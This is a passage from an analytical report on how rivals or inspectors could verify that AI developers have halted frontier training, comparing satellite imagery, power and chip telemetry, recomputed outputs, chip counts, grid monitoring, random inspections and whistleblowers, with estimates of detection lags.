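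Overestimates can also lead a rival to accuse an honest developer. Suppose a developer starts a run on 1 February, finishes it by 1 March, halts all training that day, and releases the model in June. A rival that thinks the run needed four times as much computing on the same chips would expect it to have lasted until about the end of May, and would conclude that the developer kept training during the halt. The rival would also overestimate how long training would take after a secret restart, so it may tolerate a breach lag that is too long.

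A developer that promised to stop all runs above 10^26 operations could still train most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. IT之家 reports McCandlish as saying that a 10^26 threshold can miss capable models and that Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for regulation since June. By the same arithmetic, a three-month run at that lower limit needs only about 3,200 chips, or 0.4 per cent of New Carlisle's capacity.

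backslashN calls the disclosure really bad news for most plans to verify agreements by monitoring compute. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the damage depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. He estimates that a developer using the efficiency gains of 2026 would still need about 10^26 operations to match Anthropic's Fable 5.0, and more to match Fable 5.2.

It isn't clear how far the correction applies to other companies. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, outsiders may have overestimated the others by less. He also acknowledges that labs usually keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons.

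### What each signal can show, and how late

In the table, "est." marks a lag estimated here from how the signal works.

| Signal | What it can show | What it cannot show | How often an observer can collect it | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Capacity, construction, sometimes whether cooling is running | What the chips are computing; often, who rents them | About every five days at low resolution; sharper images to order | 86 days in one public study; days for a government (est.) |
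| Thermal images from drones | Whether a building is running | Whether training or inference produces the heat | Once per flight | Hours to days (est.) |
| Electricity use | A large shutdown of chips | Reliably, a switch from training to inference | Continuously with meter access; otherwise in occasional studies | Days to weeks for a government (est.); eight months or more for the public study |
| Network traffic | Possibly, heavy exchange between sites | Training within one site | Continuously with access to the line | Days to weeks (est.) |
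| Permits and construction records | Planned capacity | Current use of the chips | When companies file or local authorities publish | Little use for dating a halt; sites take one to 3.6 years to build |
| Chip sales | Roughly how much hardware an owner has | What the owner does with it | Quarterly (est.) | Three to four months between sale and use |
| Model releases | That the developer trained a model earlier | Whether it is training now | At each release | Three months or more after training; about seven months to notice a halt (est.) |

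## Checks inside data centres that the developer has declared

A busy data centre looks much the same from outside after it switches from training to inference. A verifier with access can measure individual chips, record the data that pass between them and rerun some of their computations. These checks cover only the chips a developer has declared, so finding undeclared ones requires a separate search.

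### From logged snapshots to six layers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips keep a record of what they have trained, and much of the research on such checks starts from this proposal. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides would then check that retraining from the transcript produces the snapshot. To keep the model secret, the developer would hand over hashes of the weights (short fingerprints computed from them) instead of the weights themselves.

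It is difficult to prove that a forbidden training run did not happen. Under Shavit's design, a developer does this partly by showing which runs it did carry out. A halt should make the inspector's job easier, because inference leaves a model's weights unchanged. If a chip has served the same model since March, its snapshots of the weights from March and June should match, and the developer would have to explain any difference.

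The design aims to reveal violations from the past few months, so evidence of a breach could arrive months later if inspections are rare. It also needs chips with suitable security features. Shavit pointed out that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold might lack these features, and governments might be unable to upgrade or even locate those chips.

Two years later, Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification, each meant to provide largely independent evidence. One uses security features built into the chips, another devices that tap the network between chips, and a third sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They warned that developers could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers made substantial progress on open problems.

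Researchers have since begun to build and test some of the parts. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026), by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system for rerunning the work of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a pilot test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat checks on racks of H100 servers and publishes the results, including the failures. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a May 2026 workshop on the subject attended by over 100 researchers and engineers, and reports that many of the approaches they discussed were not yet ready for use at scale.

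### Classifying work from telemetry

The quickest of these checks uses telemetry, the measurements a chip already takes of itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power draw, temperature, how busy the processor and memory are, and how much data moves on and off the chip. None of these readings reveals the model's weights or training data.

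The researchers collected these readings during 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work, such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining, on nine kinds of chip. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell training from everything else. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time with 30 seconds of readings and almost as accurate with five. It missed about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the rest as training.

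The difference has a physical cause. During inference, a chip calculates only the model's predictions. During training, it also calculates how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the predictions do. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy for the same amount of text. A developer can slow training down or spread it out, but can't train the model without updating its weights.

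The classifier is less accurate when the operator knows how it works. Its accuracy falls to between 43 and 87 per cent when such an operator disguises training in a way that the classifier was not trained on.

False alarms would be a serious problem even at an honest site. Suppose 10,000 chips run only inference and the classifier checks each one every 30 seconds. That makes 28.8 million checks a day, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06 per cent, about 880,000 of them would be false alarms. The verifier could wait for several flags in a row before acting, but that helps less if the classifier keeps misclassifying the same unusual but innocent job. A verifier would probably have to look for patterns across many chips, which takes longer than the 30 seconds in the headline result.

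The readings must also be genuine. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company controls the underlying machine and can collect the readings itself. If the developer owns the chips, it controls all the software on them, so it could report false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari say that such a site would need tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to the verifier and proof that nobody had altered the monitoring program. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores using timing and memory measurements to supplement such guarantees.

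A verifier can attach a sensor to a chip's power cable instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 1,610 traces of the current drawn by a single chip. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguished training from other work with 97 per cent accuracy on families of models that were not in its training data.

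Kimpson's method needs no examples of forbidden work. He recorded the current while one H200 chip was idle or doing inference, and fitted a model to those recordings alone. The model flagged anything unlike them. A monitor based on it raised an alarm when the model flagged at least three of five successive five-second windows, starting one second apart. The monitor detected all 188 test episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

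One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate well, but if that rate held, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Kimpson also used a small model of 168 million weights on one chip, and did not test an operator who adapts its disguise to the detector. The experiment shows that the signal appears quickly, but not yet that an inspector could use it across a large data centre.

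The monitor also depends on the recordings of permitted work it is based on. If the inspector forgets to record one kind of declared work, the monitor raises alarms whenever that work runs, so the inspector soon notices. But an operator who trains a model during the recording can cause the monitor to treat training as normal and raise no alarm when it happens later. Running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it exposes some of these failures, but not all, so the inspector needs to control what the chips do during the recording.

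### Limiting communication between chips

A verifier can obstruct training without having to recognise it, by restricting the links between groups of chips as Scher and Thiergart proposed.

The online post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes removing the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, and limiting the remaining links to around 100 kilobytes a second per rack. It bases that limit on Google's usage in late 2025, when Google had chips equivalent to roughly three million H100s and processed about 480 trillion tokens (word fragments) a month. At 100 H100-equivalents per rack, that is about 6,200 tokens, or some 20 kilobytes, a second for each rack. The limit would therefore leave room for text but hamper services that handle video.

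Each update to a model with a trillion weights requires a two-terabyte exchange, which takes five seconds over a link running at 400 gigabytes per second and about 230 days at 100 kilobytes per second. Standard pretraining needs thousands of these exchanges, so it would be infeasible at the slower speed.

However, researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, and reinforcement learning already needs little because so much of it is inference. The post's author therefore doubts that the measures prototyped so far would slow training much. The author thinks stricter checks would make training impractical with current methods, and that developers would probably need at least a year to find new ones, unless AI sped up the research.

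A limit like this has almost no breach lag of its own, because the device blocks excess traffic as soon as somebody tries to send it. But the verifier learns only that one kind of training would be very slow, so the limit works best alongside checks on what the chips compute.

### Recomputing a sample of outputs

A verifier can find out whether a declared model produced an answer by putting the same input through the same model again. In outline, the check works like this:

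1. The developer declares which model it is running and commits to it by publishing a hash of the weights.
2. Devices on the network cables record what enters and leaves each server.
3. The verifier picks some of the recorded exchanges at random, after the event.
4. A separate set of trusted computers runs the chosen inputs through the declared model and compares the results with the recorded outputs.
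5. If they don't match, the two sides investigate.

If the developer has been using the servers to train, or to generate attempts with a model whose weights are changing, the declared model should fail to reproduce some of the traffic.

Even a small sample can reveal undeclared work, because the developer can't know in advance which exchanges the verifier will choose. Suppose a share p of the recorded work is undeclared and the verifier checks n random items, each a short stretch of one chip's work. Each check misses the undeclared work with probability 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one undeclared item is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If 1 per cent of the work is undeclared, 100 checks have a 63 per cent chance of finding some, and 299 checks have a 95 per cent chance.

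If each check has probability p of finding an undeclared item, the verifier needs 1/p checks on average to find the first one. With n checks spread evenly over each day, the mean time to detection is 1/(pn) days. The table assumes 100 checks a day. Its first two rows correspond to three-month training runs of 10^26 and 10^25 operations at a site as large as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, and the last row corresponds to a much smaller violation.

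| Undeclared share of work | Chance of catching it in one day | Mean time to detection | Time to a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 98% | 6 hours | 18 hours |
| 0.4% | 33% | 2.5 days | 7.5 days |
| 0.01% | 1% | 100 days | 300 days |

Ten times as many checks a day would make each of these times ten times shorter.

The same reasoning shows how long it takes to confirm an honest halt. If n checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that the undeclared share is below about 3/n. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 clean checks, which is 30 days at 100 a day or one day at 3,000. A developer that wants its rival to match its halt quickly therefore has a reason to ask for more checks per day.

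These figures assume that the checks make no errors. In practice, running a model twice on the same input can give different results, for instance because chips add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, current prototypes leave about 1 per cent of outputs in doubt for this reason.

Honest outputs that fail to match make small violations much harder to find. Suppose 1 per cent of honest outputs fail. An undeclared share of 0.1 per cent would raise the failure rate only to about 1.1 per cent. The verifier would need about 110,000 checks to tell those two rates apart with a 5 per cent risk of error either way, compared with 3,000 if all honest outputs matched. It would also have to know the honest failure rate very precisely. Reducing this noise could therefore shorten the lag more than buying extra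 computers for the checks. The goal in the post is to cut the share of traffic that could slip through from 1 per cent to below 0.01 per cent.

Cryptography may eventually replace some of the rerunning. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, producing them has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than the inference, although researchers have been narrowing the gap. Sampling would reduce the work, because the developer would have to prove only the responses that the verifier picked.

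Rerunning an output or proving where it came from does not show what else the chip was doing. A server could produce every declared output correctly and still have time and memory left for undeclared work.

### Accounting for memory and computing time

A verifier can rule out spare memory by having the chips fill it with data. The verifier gives the chips a seed, a starting number from which they generate a huge quantity of random-looking data, and then asks for randomly chosen pieces at short notice. Generating the data takes a while, so chips that have stored them can answer faster than chips that have to regenerate them. If the verifier confirms that the data occupy practically all of a rack's memory, no room remains for an undeclared model. The developer then reloads the permitted model and resumes serving customers.

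The threshold for "practically all" has to be very high. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* gives the example of a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, or 19.2 terabytes in total. A one-gigabyte model would fit into 0.005 per cent of that, so the check has to cover more than 99.99 per cent. The post also suggests that the wipes would have to happen every few minutes to prevent training, and questions whether that is practical.

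The verifier can account for computing time in a similar way, using a method the post calls proof of work. It reruns a sample of customer requests to measure how much computing they need, then estimates the total for all requests and compares it with what the chips could have done. The difference is either idle time or undeclared work.

The post's author thinks that this method should account for more than 95 per cent of a developer's computing, because the developer might be able to hide about 5 per cent at other sites anyway. At a site with 100,000 H100s, though, the remaining 5 per cent is 5,000 chips, more than enough for a three-month training run of 10^25 operations. Demand for inference also falls at some hours, so the verifier would need evidence that chips reported as idle really were.

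Developers could start sooner with a less exact form of accounting. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest that companies log what they use their chips for and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think additional safeguards could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to mislead the auditor.

### How long the checks take to install

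Installing a check usually takes much longer than getting evidence from it once it works. In the table, the installation times for bandwidth limits, recomputation, memory checks and proof of work come from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a paper on what a verifier could install securely with a year's notice. "Est." marks this report's own estimates, based on how each method works.

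| Method | Lag once installed | Time to install |
|---|---|---|
| Logged snapshots | Up to months, depending on how often inspectors visit | Years if chips need replacing (est.) |
| Chip telemetry | Seconds to minutes for a flag; longer to rule out a false alarm | Short on rented chips; years if new secure hardware is needed (est.) |
| Current sensors | Seconds in a test on one chip | Months or more (est.) |
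| Bandwidth limits | Almost none | Within a year |
| Recomputed outputs | Hours to months, depending on the sample and the noise | Probably within a year |
| Memory checks | Minutes to days (est.) | Perhaps not practical within a year |
| Proof of work | Days (est.) | Probably within a year, though nobody has shown a robust version |

In a later note, the post's author was more optimistic, judging that recomputation and a memory-based version of this accounting were probably workable at short notice. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a complete system meant to be installed in weeks or months, using parts that manufacturers already make. Nobody has yet done this at a large site.

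If a rival had started arranging checks when OpenAI announced either of its completed halts, training would have resumed long before the equipment was working. To confirm a short halt, the verifier needs to have the equipment in place before training stops.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably require data centres to shut down, because the technical tools for verification aren't ready. Inspectors and satellites would confirm the shutdown, and the data centres could turn back on once the tools were ready. The writer is a self-described non-expert, but the conclusion fits the installation times in the table. It implies that an agreement reached now would be far more expensive than one reached after the tools exist.

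### Whether to verify inference only

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's plan for slowing AI development, proposes first checking that monitored chips do only inference, and later adding ways to verify permitted training. The group released the plan on 9 July 2026. A follow-up post in *Plan A* the next day (Larsen, 2026) sets out research still to be done.

This order is attractive because a verifier of inference only has to check whether each output came from a model on a short permitted list. A verifier of training has to judge a process that constantly changes the model, and decide whether the data, the methods and the total amount of computing comply with the rules. The simpler check, on inference, is also the right one for confirming a complete halt.

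Amodo's work fits this approach but doesn't depend on it. Its first example of a claim that a developer might want to prove is "This compute is only being used for inference and not training", and its pilot on H200 chips tests one of the main techniques. But its examples also include a claim that training follows agreed code and data, and the firm wants several designs to be developed rather than one.

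In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, a post of 1 December, Elizabeth Lui (2026) warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on inference checks. She does not call them useless, nor does she want researchers to go straight to verifying training, which she considers arguably harder. But she points out that verifying training would let some of it continue.

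The events of 2026 support Lui's caution. A check that permits only inference would have treated the smaller training runs that OpenAI continued in August as violations. OpenAI would have had to stop them or move them to chips under different rules. Such a check is even less suited to pacing, which involves continued training. It would have suited the broader halt in September better, but developers have more often announced partial restraint than a complete stop.

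Inference checks would also not flag research that a developer's existing models do during a halt. Amodo suggests proving that a model used for internal AI research has passed certain tests. That would restrict which model the staff use, but not how much research they do with it.

How far inference checks can be trusted also depends on who is cheating. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use. Fifteen already had a commercial technical basis. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the models itself. The existing tools may therefore be good enough for a company that wants to prove its honesty, but not for a treaty between hostile states. It seems sensible to build inference checks first, as long as work on verifying training doesn't wait for them.

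### More assurance, more exposure

A verifier that can see more of what happens in a data centre can be surer that a halt is real, but it may also learn more of the developer's secrets. Current sensors reveal little about a model. A complete record of network traffic would be much stronger evidence, but it could contain customers' conversations and details of the developer's methods. If the verifier is a rival state, the developer's government will also worry that the equipment could help to steal the model's weights. A developer might reasonably prefer to leave its rival in doubt about the halt rather than accept these risks.

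One reply is to accept coarser evidence. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the imprecision of power sensors can be an advantage between rivals, because the sensors have less information to leak. But coarser evidence gives weaker assurance and probably takes longer to arrive, since the verifier needs more readings to be equally confident.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes to avoid that trade-off by recording evidence first and examining it later. Network taps inside the data centre record all the traffic, but the verifier receives only signed hashes of it. The developer keeps the original data and can't alter it without causing a mismatch with the hashes. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to load the matching data into a sealed set of computers with no outside connection. Those computers check the data against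 the hashes, rerun the work and release only an answer in a form both sides agreed in advance.

This moves much of the problem from the data to the equipment. The verifier must trust the sealed computers to work correctly, and the developer must trust them not to leak information. The draft assumes that neither side will trust complex chips made by the other, so it combines very simple devices, duplicate calculations, random inspections and continuous guarding. The security features already in some AI chips would be more convenient, but both sides would have to trust the manufacturer, and *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that they offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. Cryptographic proofs could remove much of the need for a sealed room once they take little enough computing power to be practical.

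Secrecy can also lengthen the delay after an alarm. A hash that doesn't match could mean a secret training run, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The check won't deter cheating if the verifier accepts every excuse, but the agreement will soon collapse if it treats every fault as cheating. The draft proposes a procedure, fixed in advance, in which the developer discloses more at each stage until the two sides can identify the cause. Even an honest developer may resist each further disclosure, so although the first alarm could arrive within seconds, the two sides might not agree on an explanation for weeks.

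## Searching for training at undeclared sites

A developer could pass every check at its declared data centres and still be training somewhere else. To rule that out, a verifier has to account for undeclared chips, and may spend months searching for another site even if there isn't one.

### Counting the world's AI chips

A verifier can start by estimating how many AI chips have been made and subtracting those it has traced. This is feasible because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory they use.

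Koopmanschap and Barten do this with Epoch AI's figures. Manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. In Koopmanschap and Barten's judgement, further work could trace most of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

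A million chips is a rough and very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If they were all H100s, they could do about 30 training runs at once, each taking three months and using 10^26 operations. Most of the chips probably belong to small owners with nothing to hide, but no one can confirm that from the count alone.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or, if the owner rents it out, who is using it. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres covers sites with only about 15 per cent of the world's chips, although Epoch AI looked only for large, visible sites.

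New chips are easier to track because inspectors can follow them from the factory to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this tracking worked perfectly, a verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

### Which sites are large enough to find

Koopmanschap and Barten rated four ways of finding a site that its operator has not tried to hide. The columns give the site's size in H100-equivalents.

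| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Works | Works | Works partly | Fails |
| Electricity records | Works | Works partly | Works partly | Fails |
| Documents and human sources | Works | Works | Works partly | Works partly |

Satellites cannot identify sites with fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents because the cooling equipment no longer looks unusual. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts and normally has rows of cooling towers, which stand out on a building that may cover only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

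The 10,000 figure is based only on Joshua Clymer's analysis of satellite images. His classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from better angles, but a state can refuse them entry to its airspace. As sites get smaller, electricity records become ambiguous sooner than satellite images do. A utility would easily notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but it could be a cryptocurrency mine, a paper mill or a large hospital campus. A steady load of 100 kilowatts would not stand out among the loads of millions of mid-size American businesses.

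Deliberate concealment makes undeclared sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective against a concealed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and ineffective against one with 10,000. They describe this part of their analysis as under-investigated, but still expect the larger site to be difficult to hide.

*Is a pause enforceable?*, their summary of the work, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Some runs of current interest need more than that, and others need fewer. At the speeds assumed earlier, a three-month run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s, so a satellite would probably reveal a single site built for it. A three-month run of 10^25 operations takes about 3,200, and a satellite might well miss that site. As training becomes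 more efficient, more of the runs that a halt is meant to prevent will fit into sites that are hard to find.

### A treaty with a search timetable

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, presents a draft treaty that includes a worldwide search for chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor.

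The limit of 16 H100s is low enough that an undeclared cluster just below it would need two years to reach the banned amount of training. Hobbyists would rarely exceed it by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, and would then update it at least every 90 days. Its own authorities would go through sales records, interview people who build and maintain data centres, and inspect suspicious buildings. Foreign inspectors would check that the country had not deliberately left anything out. They might visit every aluminium smelter, for instance, because a smelter uses as much power as a large data centre.

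The draft sets a target date for registering clusters of each size. The table compares these dates with the time a cluster would need to complete a run. Scher and colleagues calculated the times for 10^24 operations, and the last column shows those times multiplied by 100.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Target date | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours | 12 days |
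| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days | 32 years |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years | 200 years |

For clusters of up to 1,000 H100-equivalents, the target date falls at about the time the cluster could first complete a banned run. The largest clusters could finish one within hours, so the coalition would have to know about them before the agreement began. The plan assumes that governments are already tracking every cluster above that size by then, and that the search goes well, though nobody has tried one on this scale. Sales records would not cover every chip, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025.

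Even after a successful search, a register that countries update every 90 days could be almost three months out of date, which is long enough for a whole training run. The draft partly addresses this by requiring 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips.

A developer that announces a two-week halt has no time to build a secret data centre, because construction takes a year or more. It could only train in secret on undeclared chips that it already had or could rent. For a halt as short as OpenAI's in 2026, a search would therefore have to be largely complete before the halt began.

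### Training spread over many small sites

A developer could try to hide a training run by dividing it among many small clusters instead of using one large one. Conventional pretraining needs very fast links between chips. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before exchanging updates with the others, so much slower links between sites can be enough.

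*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research suggesting that large-scale training can now work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It warns that governments' ability to detect frontier runs physically "could erode within a decade" if this progress continues. It acknowledges that nobody knows how well such training can keep up with the frontier.

The draft treaty already prohibited this kind of training, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the prohibition was hard to enforce, because if inspectors found one small site, its operator could deny that it was part of a larger cluster.

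The post presents a simulator that estimates how well distributed training would work at scales nobody has tried. As a result, MIRI added a second limit to the treaty, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register. Each site needs room for a full copy of the model, so the limit restricts how large a model an unregistered site can train. The post estimates that the limit nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and increases the number of sites required fivefold.

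Such a run would require tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one to install and maintain the equipment. MIRI thinks the initial search for chips, reports from insiders and surprise inspections would make it highly unlikely that anyone could keep the operation secret.

That confidence seems justified only for very large runs. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates how many 16-chip sites a two-year run would need. The memory limit raises the number from about 1,300 to about 34,000 for 10^27 operations, from 131 to 298 for 10^26, and only from 13 to 15 for 10^25. A slow run of 10^25 operations, the threshold Anthropic favours, would involve so few sites and people that MIRI's argument is much weaker there.

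### Using the power grid to find small sites

Parshall, of the Canary Institute, proposes looking for these small sites through their electricity use. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 American homes. That practically rules out houses, so the search can concentrate on commercial and industrial customers.

The simplest test uses a customer's average load and load factor, which is the average load divided by the peak. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while a site that trains around the clock has a load factor close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings with an average load above 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A training site with its own meter would therefore stand out, and an inspector could visit it.

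The test is much weaker if the site accounts for only a small part of a larger customer's electricity bill. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to mask a 16-chip cluster, but fewer than 1,000 use enough to mask one with 2,048 chips. Power data can supply a list of these sites to inspect but can't show which of them, if any, has a secret cluster.

Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, at sites that Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The utility, BC Hydro, reduced the theft by more than 80 per cent by installing smart meters and comparing the power it sent out with the power it billed. But the decline took several years, and the comparison finds only unbilled electricity, so it would miss a secret training site that paid its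 bills. In Russia, finding an illegal cryptocurrency mine takes several weeks to several months, according to a news report that Parshall cites.

A faster method would be to detect the jump in electrical load when a cluster switches on. Parshall tested this by adding simulated 16-chip clusters to real load recordings from the California Institute of Technology's campus. At one building's main meter, the method detected at least 98 per cent of switch-ons, with at most 2.5 false alarms a week. At the meter for the main campus supply, it could not distinguish switch-ons from ordinary changes in the total load.

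False alarms are a bigger problem nationally. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, so one false alarm a day on each would mean about six million a month. Until the methods improve, inspectors would have to rely mainly on slower patterns in customers' electricity use.

Parshall's study covers only power from the American grid, so sites that generate their own power would need a separate search. It also assumes that the readings are genuine. That assumption may be reasonable for a government checking a company on its own territory, but a rival state would have to rely on readings from the government it suspects. Scher and colleagues note that electricity data are less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments may be more willing to share them.

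### How long random inspections take

Once screening has produced a list of candidate sites, inspectors can visit some at random. If S of the N sites on the list are covert and inspectors visit k sites, each covert site escapes inspection with probability 1 − k/N. The probability that all of them escape is about (1 − k/N)^S.

If 20 of 1,000 candidate sites are covert, inspecting 140 sites gives inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one covert site, because the probability of missing all 20 is 0.86^20, or about 5 per cent. At five inspections a week, this takes 28 weeks.

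A three-month training run would end long before that. The inspectors would make 65 visits in those 13 weeks, which would give them a 74 per cent chance of finding a site while the run was still going. They would need to make about 11 visits a week to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Better information can help the search more than extra inspectors can. The table shows how the search changes with the inspectors' knowledge and the number of covert sites.

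| Situation | Inspections for a 95% chance | Weeks at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 20 covert sites among 1,000 | 140 | 28 |
| The same, but each visit to a covert site has only a 50% chance of exposing it | 280 | 56 |
| 5 covert sites among 1,000 | 450 | 90 |
| 1 covert site among 1,000 | 950 | 190 |
| Power data cut the list to 200 and keep all 20 covert sites | 27 | About 6 |
| Power data cut the list to 200 but wrongly drop 5 of the 20 | 35 | 7 |
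| A tip narrows the search to 10 buildings, one of them covert | 10 | 2 |

Even imperfect power data shorten the search from 28 weeks to seven, well within the length of a three-month run. A good tip from an insider is even more useful, particularly if there is only one covert site.

If the inspectors find nothing in 140 visits, they have good evidence that the list doesn't contain 20 covert sites, but very little evidence that it doesn't contain one, because they would miss a single site 86 per cent of the time. They also learn nothing about sites missing from the list. If there are 20 covert sites and the inspectors find one, they would still have to find the other 19 to stop the run.

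Parshall applies the same formula to the whole United States to calculate how many inspections a year would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one covert site within two years. Each cell gives the number of covert sites in the run, then the number of inspections a year.

| Size of the run | 16-chip sites | 128-chip sites | 2,048-chip sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 13; about 24,100 | 2; about 8,200 | 1; about 330 |
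| 10^26 operations | 131; about 2,650 | 18; about 1,630 | 1; about 330 |
| 10^27 operations | 1,313; about 270 | 174; about 180 | 12; 77 |

Large training runs are easier to find because they need more sites or bigger ones. Finding a run of 10^25 operations on 16-chip sites would take almost as many inspections a year as the roughly 30,000 made by OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency.

These numbers are somewhat optimistic because they depend on inspectors knowing how large the covert sites are and recognising one whenever they visit it. If inspectors don't know the size, a run of 10^26 requires about 6,750 inspections a year and a run of 10^25 about 40,000. The numbers also depend on power data exposing every site that makes up a large share of its customer's load. When Parshall tried a very simple check of monthly consumption, it missed 17 to 26 per cent of those sites. Allowing for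 such misses would roughly double the number of inspections.

The two-year window comes from an estimate of the longest training run worth starting. Beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. Parshall estimates this limit at about two years under a treaty that had greatly slowed AI research, but only about four and a half months at today's pace of progress. A two-year search would therefore be far too slow to verify a halt outside such a treaty.

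A cheating developer gains little protection from random inspections by training faster. To do the same amount of computing in four and a half months instead of two years, it would need more than five times as many sites, so inspectors would find one sooner. By Parshall's formula, inspectors would need about 2,650 inspections a year to catch a run of 10^26 operations on 16-chip sites, whichever of the two lengths it was. At that rate, they would find the first site after about eight months on average in a two-year run, and after about six weeks in a run of four and a half months.

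## Evidence from staff, documents and outside evaluators

One good tip can save months of inspections in a search for hidden training sites. Such tips can come from a developer's staff, some of whom know about a halt or a restart on the day it happens. A rival learns of it later, after an employee decides to talk and somebody checks the story.

### What staff and documents can reveal

An engineer working on a training run knows whether it is still going, and usually knows which model it is for and where the chips are. No satellite image or power reading shows all of that. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking that countries obey a ban on some AI research. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects.

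A whistleblower risks losing their job and, in a state project, perhaps going to prison. Most of the delay is the wait for somebody to accept that risk, so it depends on how many people know about the training. Suppose a developer secretly restarts training, and each person who knows has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in any month. The chance that at least one of them reports it within three months is more than 99 per cent if 200 people know (1 − 0.99^600), and 26 per cent if ten people know.

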